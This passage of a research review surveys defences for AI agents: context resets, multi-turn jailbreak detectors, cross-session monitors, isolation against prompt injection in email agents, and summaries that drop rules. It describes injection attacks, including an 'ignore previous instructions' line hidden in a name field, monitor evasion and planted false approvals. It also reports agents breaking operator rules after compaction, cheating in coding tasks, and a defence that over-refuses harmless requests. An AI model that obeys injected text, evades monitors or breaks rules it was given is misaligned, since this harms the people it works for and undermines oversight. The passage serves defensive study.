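The resets may not account for all of GPT-4o's 24-point gain, though. Khalid and colleagues report that GPT-4o went through about 51 pieces per reset, and an average task had about six pieces, so a reset occurred in roughly one task out of eight or nine. A reset can change the outcome only of a task in which it occurs, so resets at that rate could add at most about 12 points. The average may hide far more frequent resets in some kinds of task. Khalid and colleagues also took their comparison scores from Laban and Hayashi's paper instead of running those conditions again, so other differences between the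 two sets of experiments may have added to the gain.

Their comparison of triggers avoids some of this problem because every version used the same rewriting procedure and was measured against the same baseline. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 50 questions for each of three tasks and reset it when its entropy rose (ERGO's trigger), at random, or after every five pieces. ERGO's trigger did best on all three tasks. In the function-calling task, it raised accuracy by 12.5 points, compared with 8.5 for fixed resets and 4.5 for random ones, and used fewer resets than either. This is reasonable evidence that timing matters, although a four-point difference on 50 questions is small. In the database task, ERGO gained 40 points and fixed resets gained 26.1, but ERGO reset the model 96 times and the fixed schedule only 44, so the number of resets could explain the difference as much as their timing.

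Resetting more often did not always improve performance. When Khalid and colleagues lowered the threshold to zero, so that any rise in entropy caused a reset, the model did no better than at 0.03 and sometimes did worse. Every rewrite can lose a detail, and each reset requires two extra calls to the model. Setting the threshold too high was also harmful, because the harness then did not reset when the model was confused.

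### Uncertainty and manipulation

Khalid and colleagues measured whether models completed tasks correctly. They didn't test whether ERGO protects a model from someone trying to mislead it, and there are two reasons to doubt that it would.

A manipulated model may be confident. After Shnaidman's simulated user pressured it, Qwen2.5-14B assigned more than 95% of its probability to the wrong answer, so its entropy over the possible answers was low. Entropy might rise briefly while a model changes its position, and ERGO could detect that rise. But if a model moves smoothly from one confident view to another, or agrees readily from the start, ERGO would not trigger a reset.

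The rewrite could also carry the manipulation into the new context. ERGO keeps what the user said, which works when the user is honest and the model's replies are the problem. Its rewriting step aims to preserve task information and reduce ambiguity, not to remove pressure from the user. If the user is applying pressure, that step might combine ten weak arguments into one clear and forceful request, and the fresh instance would have no record of the buildup. In Shnaidman's experiment, a neutral summary failed to restore the original behaviour in 3 of 14 cases, even though it included a warning that no user claim should count as verified evidence.

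The email agent has an advantage here because the manager is its user and the supplier's messages arrive as tool results. A version of ERGO that rewrote only the manager's messages would leave out the supplier's arguments. But it would also leave out the mail the agent needs, so the harness would have to fetch that mail again, with the arguments still in it.

A later method, *ACR* (2026), chooses when to intervene by reading the conversation instead of measuring entropy. A monitoring model looks for history that has become noisy, misleading, inconsistent or too long, and picks one of six ways to rewrite it. Such a monitor could in principle detect pressure even when the main model remains confident. But it is instructed to flag only problems likely to affect the model's reasoning, and if the harness can't parse the monitor's output, it passes on the original history unchanged. That default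 is sensible for accuracy, but a safety measure would need to pause or reset when parsing fails.

### Using the full history to detect an attack

Some defences instead rely on the long conversation that a reset would delete. TRACE, the defence that Miah and colleagues tested against repeated attempts, trains a model to assess the whole conversation before it answers each message. The model lists any of 11 signs of manipulation it finds, such as emotional pressure, claims of authority and gradual escalation. It then writes the best innocent explanation of the user's requests and the best hostile one, and scores how plausible each is. It uses these to derive a risk score from 1 to 5, which determines whether it answers normally, answers with caution or declines.

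Miah and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way on 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 that touched on sensitive subjects but were harmless. They tested it against seven kinds of multi-turn attack, using 120 harmful requests. Attacks succeeded 14.5% of the time on average, compared with 74.9% for the same model without a defence and 31.4% for the best alternative. TRACE also fully answered 93.3% of sensitive but harmless questions, almost the same as the undefended model, while the best alternative answered 53.1%.

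TRACE found at least one sign of manipulation in 4% of first turns in attack conversations, and in 85% by the seventh turn. The rate stayed near zero throughout ordinary conversations. A five-turn cap would end an attack before TRACE had most of this evidence, and the attacker would begin the next session with no record of the earlier signs.

This doesn't prove that the history itself made the difference. Attackers tend to save their most harmful requests for the end, so a seventh message may look more suspicious than a first one even when read alone. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide a better comparison in *THRD*, because they tested their history-based defence alongside two that judge each message separately. Against one kind of attack, the single-message defences were nearly enough, holding the success rate to between 2.4% and 6.7%. Against another, which coordinated its messages more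 carefully, the success rate with those defences was between 17.5% and 86.2%. The history-based defence kept the rate between 0.2% and 4.0% across both attacks and both of the small models tested.

THRD needs no training. It gives the current message a risk score R from 1 to 5, checks the earlier conversation for signs of escalation, and checks whether the model's last reply might have helped an attacker. It then combines them:

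F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × Ω

Here Ω is the level of concern from the history and the last reply. Ω counts in full when the current message looks harmless (R = 1), but the history adds nothing when the message is openly harmful (R = 5), because that message is enough on its own. The defence adds a penalty when the total has not fallen for several turns in a row. Over 70% of the multi-turn attacks became detectable only on the second turn or later.

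Once THRD has refused a message, it refuses everything else in that conversation. Ma and colleagues argue that later messages are probably part of the same attack, and that reconsidering them would give the attacker more chances. A reset would do the opposite, letting the attacker start fresh after every session. But THRD also wrongly refused 12.4% of harmless test questions on one model and 18.8% on the other, about three percentage points more than the models did without it. In a long conversation, one such mistake would block all the work that followed. An attacker can also avoid the block by opening a new conversation, unless the system keeps a record across conversations.

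Both defences also leave the manipulative text in the context of the model that has to resist it. TRACE's assessment is part of the model's output, and Miah and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the assessment's format might try to influence it or choose tactics that match none of the 11 signs.

### Resetting the agent and keeping the record

A harness can reset the agent and still keep the full log for a separate monitor. The monitor can then detect an attacker who comes back after a reset.

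Even a mediocre monitor would change the repeated-attempt calculation a great deal. Suppose again that each session has a 2% chance of success, and that the monitor recognizes one failed attempt in five and blocks the attacker for good. Each session then ends in success with probability 0.02, in a block with probability 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.196, and otherwise in another attempt. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

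0.02 / (0.02 + 0.196) ≈ 9%

instead of 87% over 100 sessions. If the monitor recognized only one failure in twenty, the figure would be 29%. The calculation assumes that a blocked attacker can't return under another name, which is often false for email.

The record can be much smaller than a full transcript. *Magnet* (2026) describes a detector that works from a list of the components an attack would require. After each session, it marks which components the user has obtained, and the marks accumulate:

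V = v(1) OR v(2) OR … OR v(n)

Each v is a row of ones and zeros for one session, and V has a one in every position where at least one session has a one. A user might ask for a login form in one session and code that sends email in another, and each request would look ordinary on its own. Resetting the agent between the two sessions doesn't erase the ones in V, and a reviewer can see why the system raised an alarm. The method depends on experts having listed the right components in advance.

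An attacker could evade a record kept for each user by using several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a monitor that compares activity across accounts. The monitor scores how suspicious each request is and groups it with similar requests from other sessions. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model examines the related sessions together and decides whether to refuse the latest request.

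In simulated traffic with ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor with a shared record across sessions caught 81% to 87% of attacks while refusing something in 2% to 3% of the harmless conversations. A single-session monitor caught 75% with a similar rate of refusals. When the ratio rose to 100 to one, the shared-record monitor caught 65.8% and the single-session monitor 55%. The shared-record monitor also detected attacks about 30% earlier and added almost no delay for around 99% of requests. Its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, and Brown and colleagues say it doesn't solve the problem.

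The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across separate sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose over the first few thousand tokens and then leveled off. For this monitor at least, a record that spans sessions was more useful than very long sessions, so this kind of monitoring suits an agent that resets frequently.

Even when the full record is kept, a monitor may work better if it reads only selected parts. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, studied attacks spread over many sessions, in which the agent's own context resets but harmful material builds up elsewhere, such as in files or a database. A monitor that received every message in order detected roughly half as many attacks on a harder set of scenarios as on an easier one, although the text fitted comfortably within its context window. A monitor that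 saw only the 50 most suspicious fragments did better on both sets. The study used only 54 scenarios per set and models from a single company, and Azarafrooz was testing his own design.

The monitor is also a language model reading text that an attacker may have written, so manipulation can build up in its context too. During two months of testing, people trying to break Brown and colleagues' system planted false approvals for it to read, and it caught them in 528 of 644 sessions. A developer could store the record permanently and, for each decision, give the monitor a fresh context containing a small selection of evidence. For the email agent, that evidence might be the supplier's last few requests about the invoice, the number of times the supplier has asked, and the firm's own record of what it owes.

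## Separate short contexts for each part of a task

Context isolation can also keep dangerous text out of the agent's main context from the start. A worker reads the supplier's message in its own short context and passes back only a few values. Unlike a full reset, this leaves the manager's instructions and the week's progress in place.

### More steps, more chances

An injected instruction that stays in the context can affect the agent at every step, so the risk grows as it does when an attacker keeps starting new sessions. If the agent has a 5% chance of obeying the instruction at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance that it obeys at least once is 23% over 5 steps and 64% over 20. If a worker read the message in a single step and then shut down, the chance would stay at 5%. Many newer models obey injected text far less often, but the email agent takes hundreds of steps a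 week, and a 0.1% chance per step still adds up to 26% over 300 steps.

Isolation doesn't limit how often the agent opens the message. If the agent opens it ten times, ten workers read the injected line. If each worker independently has a 5% chance of following the line, the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

These figures are probably too high, because the steps are unlikely to be independent. As an extreme case, suppose the agent always obeys 5% of injected texts and never obeys the rest. The average chance per step is still 5%, but running for 20 steps instead of one does not increase the risk.

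Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, measured how close real agents come to that extreme. They replayed AgentDojo runs up to the step where the agent first read the injected text, then let it finish the task four or eight times from exactly that point. If p(s) is the share of runs from starting point s in which the agent obeyed, and ȳ is the share over all runs, their measure is

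V = Var[p(s)] / ȳ(1 − ȳ)

V is 1 if the starting point fully determines whether the agent obeys, and 0 if the agent is equally likely to obey from every starting point. For Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, V was 0.91 when the model acted without reasoning first and 0.62 when it reasoned. The outcome therefore depended mostly on the situation in which the agent read the text, though less so when it reasoned first.

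Persistence can still do harm when V is high. An agent that obeys every time from some starting point might give in at once, or it might resist for a few steps and give in later, while the text is still in its context. In the runs where Qwen3-8B obeyed without reasoning, it took a harmful action in the same step as the first reading in only 29% of banking runs and 66% of workplace-chat runs. In the rest it acted later, though sometimes it may have needed a preparatory step first, such as looking up an account. Deleting the injected text after the first reading would show how many of the later actions depended on the text staying in context, but Jia and colleagues did not try this.

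The AgentDojo figures given earlier seem to bear more directly on the value of extra chances. Attacks on four-step tasks succeeded only about a quarter as often when the injected text arrived one step later, though some of that drop may have occurred because agents finished their tasks before reaching the text. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) counts such cases separately, using GPT-4o-mini on 20 office tasks. The attack succeeded in 12 runs with the text in the first tool result, 4 with it in the second and 2 with it in the third. At each of the two later positions, the agent stopped before reaching the text in 13 of the 20 runs. Among the runs that did reach it, the agent obeyed in 12 of 18, 4 of 7 and 2 of 7, a gentler decline, though one based on very few runs.

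### How AGENTSYS reads a message

AGENTSYS, the system that Wen and colleagues built in February 2026, restricts what a worker can return. Before the supplier's message is opened, the main agent declares what it expects back, for example a sender (text), an invoice number (text) and an amount (number). Nothing in the message can influence the main agent at that point, so the supplier can't persuade it to ask for more.

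The harness then opens the message and gives it to a new worker, along with the list of expected values and a short record of the tool calls so far. The worker doesn't receive the manager's request or the main agent's history. It fills in the values and returns them as JSON, a standard format for structured data. If the reply is valid JSON, the harness adds it to the main context. The harness then discards the worker's context, including the line about forwarding invoices.

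A worker sometimes needs further tools, such as one to open an attachment, and each extra call starts another worker beneath it. If a worker's call could change something, as sending or deleting does, a separate model called the validator first compares the call with the manager's request and the record of tool calls. The validator never reads the message, so an attacker can influence it only through the contents of the calls. If the validator rejects a call, another model called the sanitizer deletes anything in the message that looks like an instruction, and the worker starts again. After a fixed number of attempts, the worker reports a failure.

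Wen and colleagues tested each part on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini.

| Version | Attacks that succeeded (%) | Tasks completed when there was no attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.66 | 63.54 |
| Validator and sanitizer, no isolation | 8.62 | 62.49 |
| Isolation alone | 2.19 | 56.10 |
| Isolation and validator | 1.54 | 57.66 |
| Isolation, with every result sanitized | 0.18 | 50.85 |
| All parts | 0.78 | 64.36 |

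Isolation alone prevented about 93% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The validator and sanitizer lowered the attack rate further, but they had a larger effect on ordinary work, where the success rate rose from 56.10% to 64.36%. The reason for this rise isn't clear. Wen and colleagues explain that the sanitizer lets a worker recover from contaminated text, but these runs contained no such text. The validator may have stopped workers from taking unnecessary actions, or some of the difference may be chance.

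The AGENTSYS paper also reports that the full system did slightly better than the undefended agent on ordinary work, at 64.36% against 63.54%, but this depends on how the scores are averaged. Each figure is the mean of four scores, for banking, workplace chat, travel and office work, and the four areas have different numbers of tasks. Counted task by task, AGENTSYS completed 64 of 97 and the undefended agent completed 66. It is fairer to say that GPT-4o-mini completed about as many tasks with the defence as without it, though it used about four times as many tokens.

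The effect on security and completed tasks varied between models. With GPT-4o, AGENTSYS reduced successful attacks from 51.68% to 2.54%, and completed tasks rose from 67 to 73. With GPT-5.1, the newest model in the study, successful attacks fell from 3.79% to 0.28%, but completed tasks fell from 82 to 72. A developer using a strong model may therefore lose more completed tasks for a smaller reduction in successful attacks. The smaller reduction can still be worthwhile for an agent with access to a bank account, since attackers can email it as often as they like.

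### What the restricted format lets through

A text field can hold an instruction, such as a name field that Wen and colleagues describe, where a person's name is followed by an order to ignore previous instructions. They also tested attacks on the return format. One attack injected an instruction for the worker to add an extra entry to the data it sent back, and it succeeded in 1.43% of attempts. When another model repeatedly rewrote the attack in response to its failures, the success rate reached 2.06% overall and 6.94% in banking tasks. The harness checks only that the reply is valid JSON, so it can accept an entry that the main agent didn't request. A few lines of ordinary code could remove such entries, but would not remove an instruction inside a requested entry.

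A false value is harder to stop, because it needs no instruction. If the supplier's message gives new bank details and the main agent has asked for an account number, the worker will correctly return the new one. A number, a date or a choice from a fixed list leaves much less room for an instruction than free text does, but it can still be wrong. The harness has to check the account against the firm's own records before the agent pays.

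Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested how well separate contexts protect an email assistant from injected instructions. They split the assistant, built on the open-source agent platform OpenClaw, into two agents. The first reads the mail and writes a summary but has no tool for sending anything. The second can send mail but sees only the summary. The test used 649 emails containing injected instructions, all of which had already succeeded once against a single agent running GPT-5 mini. Two attacks (0.31%) succeeded against the two-agent design with free-form summaries, and 92 (14.18%) succeeded against a single agent with a fixed summary format. None succeeded when two agents were combined with the fixed format.

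Even so, injected content appeared in 63.7% of the structured summaries. The attacks failed because the second agent did not act on it. Cheng and Tsao think the summary removes the persuasive framing that makes an injection work. They didn't test attacks designed to survive summarizing, and one of the summary's fields is a list of "action items", an obvious target for an attacker.

The comparison also somewhat overstates the effect of the weaker defence, the fixed format. Jia and colleagues found that when an agent reasons before acting, a second run of the same case can have a different outcome up to 35% of the time. Some of the 649 attacks would therefore probably have failed on a second try even with no defence. This variation can't explain a fall to two successes, so the case for separating the agent that reads from the agent that sends remains strong.

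Text can also get around the boundary. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) describes 479 attacks in which injected content passes through several steps before doing harm, with 87% taking three or more. Some of the paths run through files and work delegated to sub-agents. The attacks come from a search for successful ones, so the figures don't show how common such paths are in practice. But the attacks do show a weakness in discarding a worker's context. If a worker saves the supplier's attachment to a shared folder, the injected line stays there after the context is discarded, and another worker can read it the next day. Stored notes create the same problem.

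### Isolation for better performance

Developers also isolate contexts to make agents more capable, rather than to guard against attackers. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) observe in *HyMem* that search results, failed attempts and page clutter grow much faster than the plan, until the plan is a small fraction of what the model reads.

In HyMem, a planner keeps the main context for the whole task. When a job needs tools, the harness creates an executor with a fresh context. The executor searches and reads, then returns its findings, the evidence and sources for them, and any remaining gaps. For difficult analysis, the planner can start a separate reasoning session, which returns a conclusion with its supporting facts, assumptions and a confidence level. The harness discards the context of each executor and reasoning session after it returns its results. It also rewrites the planner's history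 into structured notes at set points, such as after eight planner turns.

Wang and colleagues compared HyMem with ReAct, the common design in which one context holds everything. With DeepSeek-V4 as the model, HyMem correctly answered 66.7% of questions on GAIA, a test for general assistants, and ReAct answered 56.6%. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions with a fixed collection of documents, the scores were 61.3% and 56.6%. Most of the gain on BrowseComp-Plus came from the hardest third of the questions, where HyMem scored 30% and ReAct scored 14%. On the easiest third, HyMem scored 90%, below ReAct's 94%.

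AGENTSYS shows a similar pattern. Tasks that needed more than three tool calls contributed 24.58 points to its overall score, compared with 19.08 for the undefended agent. Shorter tasks contributed 39.78 points, compared with 44.46. Both systems that use separate contexts seem to lose a little on short tasks, where handovers help little, and gain on long ones, where raw tool results would otherwise accumulate. Security and capability therefore largely coincide on long tasks, because the raw results that carry injected instructions also crowd out the plan. A developer can remove both problems by keeping those results away from the main agent.

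The gains depend on the model. With the smaller Qwen3-32B, HyMem scored 33.0% on GAIA against ReAct's 11.8%, but only 25.3% on BrowseComp-Plus against ReAct's 32.0%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model must be able to follow the handover rules and produce reliable structured replies. Isolation also explains only part of the gain. On BrowseComp-Plus with DeepSeek-V4, removing the separate reasoning sessions lowered the score by 5 points, while removing the structured notes lowered it by 9.

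The two aims conflict over how much a worker should send back. HyMem's executor returns passages of evidence for the planner to weigh, and a passage from a hostile page could include an injected instruction. Wang and colleagues did not test HyMem against attacks. AGENTSYS returns less, which is safer but can omit something important. If the supplier's message mentions that the firm has already paid the invoice, a worker that can return only a sender, a number and an amount cannot report that fact. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that formats are hard to choose in advance for exploratory tasks. As a compromise, the worker could also return a flag from a short fixed list, such as "possible duplicate", which would tell the main agent to ask a further question or call in a person.

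### When workers see only fragments

Isolation protects an agent from hostile text in its data, but it may help a hostile user, because a worker that sees only its own part of a task may not recognize that the whole task is harmful. If the intruder in the manager's account asks for the staff's bank details, one worker might look up an employee's record while another formats a list, and each job would be ordinary on its own.

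Hagag, Anderson and colleagues tested this in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), using harmful tasks for browsers, desktop computers and code. They kept the tasks the same and changed only how many agents worked on them, what each agent could do and how much it could see. In most arrangements, teams completed more of the harmful tasks than a single agent. The largest increase came on browser tasks with GPT-4o, when an agent called an orchestrator divided the work among specialists that could each perform only certain actions, such as clicking or filling in a field. These teams completed roughly three to four times as many harmful tasks as a single agent and did slightly better on harmless ones. A developer who tested only ordinary performance would therefore see an improvement.

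The effect depended on the model and the setting. GPT-4o was slightly safer when it handed browser tasks to one general-purpose worker than when it worked alone. Weaker models became much less safe, but models with stronger safety training changed little in most settings. GPT-5.4 completed none of the harmful coding tasks, either alone or with specialists, and at most 3% of the browser tasks in any arrangement.

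Hagag and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to fragmentation, since each specialist sees too little to recognize the harm. Fragmentation can't be the whole explanation, because the orchestrator had the full request and also refused less often. At the planning stage, GPT-4o refused 75% of the harmful browser tasks when working alone and 45% when orchestrating four specialists. Hagag and colleagues describe a gap in responsibility, in which the orchestrator divides the work without assessing it and no other agent can. An agent that sees the full request may still need an explicit instruction to assess it for harm.

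Showing everything to every agent did not reliably help. When GPT-4o agents worked as equals and could each see the overall goal, they completed fewer harmful browser tasks than a single agent, but more harmful desktop and coding tasks. Giving all the agents a shared history clearly helped in only one of six combinations of task type and team structure. A shared history would also undo the protection against injected text, because whatever one worker read would reach the others.

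The study covered only malicious users, not prompt injection, and its teams had no monitor to check their work, so it doesn't show that a system like AGENTSYS is less safe overall. Its findings are relevant to the AGENTSYS validator, though, which checks the tool calls that workers make but not those of the main agent. If the main agent accepts a harmful request from its user, nothing else in AGENTSYS examines the request as a whole.

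### Who should see the whole task

A separate checker could see the entire task without reading the untrusted material. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a checker in a working product. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) handles most of the approvals a user would otherwise give by hand. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not tool results, which could contain injected text, or the agent's own explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision.

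The classifier checks delegated work twice. The first check happens when the main agent hands a task to a subagent, Anthropic's term for a worker. Inside the subagent's context, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so any task would look authorized. The classifier therefore has to compare the task with what the user said before the handover is complete. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did, in case something it read took control of it. If the review finds a problem, the harness still delivers the result with a warning attached, and the main agent has to decide what to do with a result that may be compromised.

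In tests that were not specific to delegated work, the full classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. It did worse on this test when it was also given the agent's messages and the tool results. Anthropic considered the results good enough for wide use and has since made the feature standard on several plans, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

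With this restricted view, the classifier can't tell where the agent got a value. If the email agent tries to pay an invoice, a checker like this sees the account number but not whether it came from the firm's records or from the supplier's message. The harness has that information, since it assigned each worker the document to read. It could label every returned value with its source and give the checker those labels, along with the manager's messages and a list of all the actions by the main agent and its workers. The checker could then stop a payment to an account number that appears only in a supplier's email. The list would also show the intruder's request for bank details, the search through the staff records and the message to an outside address together, even if a different worker had carried out each part.

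## Summaries that drop the rules

Context isolation slows the growth of the main context, but the manager's messages and the workers' results still pile up there. When the harness compacts that context, it replaces the instructions the manager has given during the week with a summary. The email agent's rule against deleting unchecked mail, which the manager gave on Wednesday, exists only in that context. If the summary leaves it out, the agent continues the same task with the same tools but without the rule.

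### How compaction works

Compaction begins when the history reaches a set length. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write the trigger as

ℓ(H) ≥ α × L

where ℓ(H) is the length of the history in tokens, L is the context window and α is a fraction that the developer chooses. Harnesses typically set α at 90% to 95%, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. At 150,000 tokens a day, an email agent with a one-million-token window would first compact after about six days. A developer who wants to save money can set the trigger much lower.

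The harness then usually keeps the system message unchanged, and some harnesses also keep the latest turns or the current files word for word. The harness prompts a model, often the one doing the task, to summarize the rest. In its default prompt, described earlier, Anthropic asks for anything helpful. The open-source agent OpenClaw uses a stricter prompt, called Pi, with fixed headings that include the goal, constraints and preferences, progress, and next steps.

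The length of the summary hardly depends on the length of the history. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, summarized a 10,000-token history in an average of 672 tokens and a 100,000-token history in 857. A rule in the longer history therefore has to share almost the same space with ten times as much material. On recorded agent sessions, summaries kept up to about 90% of the rules from the shorter histories. For the longer ones, the best open-weight model and prompt kept 36%.

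Finally, the harness opens a new context containing the system message, the summary and an instruction to continue. Nothing in this text shows the agent that a rule is missing.

### Why a prohibition is easy to leave out

People describe progress by saying what they have done, what remains and what would help. A prohibition is none of these, so a summary can omit it and still seem complete. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to inspect a failed software deployment and plan how to restore the previous version. The operator adds, "Do not execute a production rollback or change live traffic." If a preliminary check fails, the agent must report it and wait for the release owner.

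The check fails, and the harness replaces the history with a summary. One version of the summary accurately states that the objective is to recover the service, that the check failed and that a direct rollback is available, but it leaves out the operator's rule. The agent's job was to prepare a rollback, but this summary reads like a reason to carry one out, and the agent does so on its next turn. When the summary also includes the rule, the same model asks the release owner for permission.

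Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task, and that it can continue without the rules, though not correctly. Rules are also harder to recover than a record of completed work. The email agent can look in the invoice folder to see what it has filed, but nothing in the mailbox shows that the manager wants to approve deletions. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

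A rule's position also affects whether a summary keeps it. With the Pi prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of the rules that Wang and colleagues placed at the start of a 100,000-token agent session, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those at the end. Halving the session's length raised the figure for rules at the start to 59% but barely changed the figure for those at the end. Early rules probably fare worse because they are furthest from the request for a summary, which comes at the end of the history. People tend to give standing rules early in a session, where summaries are most likely to drop them.

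Asking the summarizing model to keep the rules helps, but in tests on long chats, most rules were still lost. Adding a sentence with that request raised the share of rules that survived from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for a smaller Qwen model. These chats were an especially hard test because each was about 128 separate conversations joined together, and most of the text had nothing to do with the rule.

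Wang and colleagues report that an average of 17% of rules survived across all their methods, but results varied widely. The average includes two methods that don't use a language model to write a summary and kept almost no rules. GPT-5.4-mini with the Pi prompt kept 98% of the rules in research sessions but 6.7% in the chats. A developer can't infer much about one agent's summaries from tests on another's.

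### Governance Decay

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often losing a rule leads an agent to break it. Each episode began with a rule, continued with a long stretch of harmless work, and ended with a request that the agent could fulfil only by breaking the rule. The agent answered with a single tool call, and a program checked whether the call had the forbidden effect, such as sending an email outside the company.

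Chen defines decay as the violation rate after compaction minus the rate before it, for the same request r:

decay = v(C(H), r) − v(H, r)

Here v is the probability of a violation, H is the full history and C(H) is the compacted one. The study covered nine tasks and seven models. Each model ran each task three times in each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. The conditions included the full history, the compacted history and a history that never contained the rule.

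| Rule | Type | Decay (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | Organization's own | 67 |
| Send no email outside the company | Organization's own | 62 |
| Do not send status reports by email | Organization's own | 43 |
| Spend no more than $100 | Organization's own | 43 |
| Deploy only in one region | Organization's own | 33 |
| Do not destroy production data | Safety norm | 14 |
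| Do not read a secret access key | Safety norm | 10 |
| Do not disclose a customer's social security number | Safety norm | 0 |
| Do not disable audit logs | Safety norm | 0 |

No model broke a rule when it had the full history. After one compaction, the models broke a rule in 30% of episodes overall. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 had the highest rates, at 59% each, followed by GPT-5.4-mini at 41%, Qwen3.6-27B at 30%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 19%, Gemini 3.5 Flash at 4% and GLM-5.1 at zero. When Chen repeated the experiment with five of the models and twice as many repetitions, compaction raised the violation rate by 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 43).

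Decay averaged 50 points for the organization's own rules and 6 points for the safety norms. Trained refusals can hold even when the summary has lost the rule, but models have no such training about a $100 spending limit. The difference therefore doesn't mean that summaries preserve safety norms better. The six-point figure is also rough, since it corresponds to about five violations in 84 episodes.

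Models that had never seen the rule took the forbidden action in 47% of episodes, compared with 30% after compaction, so compaction removed about two thirds of the rule's protection on average. DeepSeek did worse after compaction (59%) than with no rule at all (37%). Chen suggests that the summary makes the pending task look normal while discarding the rule, but with 27 episodes in each condition, the difference could be due to chance.

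To check whether lost rules explained the violations, Chen had a language model judge whether each summary still contained the rule. The violation rate was 0% in the 90 episodes where the summary kept the rule and 38% in the 315 where it dropped the rule. These totals include episodes in which Chen added outside text, which can influence what a summary omits. A simpler keyword check covering all seven models gave similar rates of 1% and 43%.

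Chen deliberately set a tight word limit on the summaries, which probably raised the headline figure. As the limit dropped from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and the share of episodes with a violation rose from 7% to 28%. Real summaries are usually longer than 15 words, but they also cover far more material than Chen's, which condensed histories of only a few thousand tokens. Wang and colleagues' summaries were on average 182 times shorter than the histories they replaced.

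### Summaries of summaries

A long-running agent compacts its context many times, and each summary could drop a rule. If each summary keeps a given rule with probability k, independently of the others, the rule survives n summaries with probability k^n. If k is 80%, a rule has about a 33% chance of surviving five summaries. The real chance could be higher, because once a rule is in a short summary, there is less other text to crowd it out of the next one.

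In Chen's experiment, the violation rate rose from zero to 78% over four rounds of compaction. Salle and colleagues followed coding agents for longer, on tasks with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. In their prompt, they explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Even so, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules out of three, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65.

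Some of that increase may come from a change in which models were still compacting. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary and never omitted all three, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73. If the later summaries came mostly from models that lose more rules, the average would rise even without compounding. The lost rules can't explain why agents in this experiment started to cheat, because the cheating began before the first compaction. An agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to write it into a summary.

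### Deletion, length and the choice of summarizer

Agents can also neglect rules that are still in a long context, so Chen tested whether length could explain the violations. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when it received an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens that included it. With a summary that omitted the rule, the model broke it in 60% of runs. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, violations fell to zero.

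The last two conditions differ only in whether the rule is present, so comparing them gives strong evidence that deleting it caused the violations. The test of length is weaker, because an agent may handle 5,900 tokens easily and still neglect a rule after 300,000.

GLM had no violations after compaction in the main experiment, which could be because it is a careful agent or because it writes good summaries. Chen tested this with the five organizational rules by having one model write the summary and another act on it. The table gives the percentage of runs with a violation.

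| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acting | GLM acting | Claude acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM broke the rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's, so its good record came mostly from its summaries. But the agent also matters a good deal once the summary has dropped the rule. With DeepSeek's summaries, the violation rate ranged from 33% when Claude was the agent to 93% when DeepSeek was. The table therefore supports Chen's conclusion that the summarizer causes the failures, but not Chen's claim that the agent doesn't. Each figure comes from 15 runs, so smaller differences may be noise.

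A developer can apply this result by keeping the same agent and having a different model write its summaries. The prompt and software also matter. GLM broke the rules in 14 of 20 runs when LangMem, a widely available memory library, handled the summarizing.

### Why rules in the system message survived

Chen also put the same organizational rules in different parts of the context. Decay was 50 points when the rule was in a user's message, 45 in a memory entry, 33 in a tool result and zero in the system message.

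The result is zero because the harness copies the system message unchanged into the new context, so the summarizer can't drop it. Models may also give the system message more weight, but that isn't needed to explain the result. A harness that summarized the system message along with everything else would not provide this protection.

*Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports the same division in recorded histories from two agent frameworks, AutoGen and OpenHands. Santos-Grueiro placed rules in these histories and shortened the histories with the frameworks' own methods. Rules in the system message always survived. Once the history had filled the space allowed, at most 16% of rules in the ordinary history survived, except under methods that exceeded the limit.

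Keeping the start of the conversation can protect a rule too. In Chen's comparison of compaction methods, agents broke the rules in 38% of runs when the harness kept only recent turns and in none when it kept the oldest and newest turns. But Chen always put the rule at the start. The manager's instruction from Wednesday would fall in the middle of the week's history, so this method would delete it.

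### The Missing Boundary

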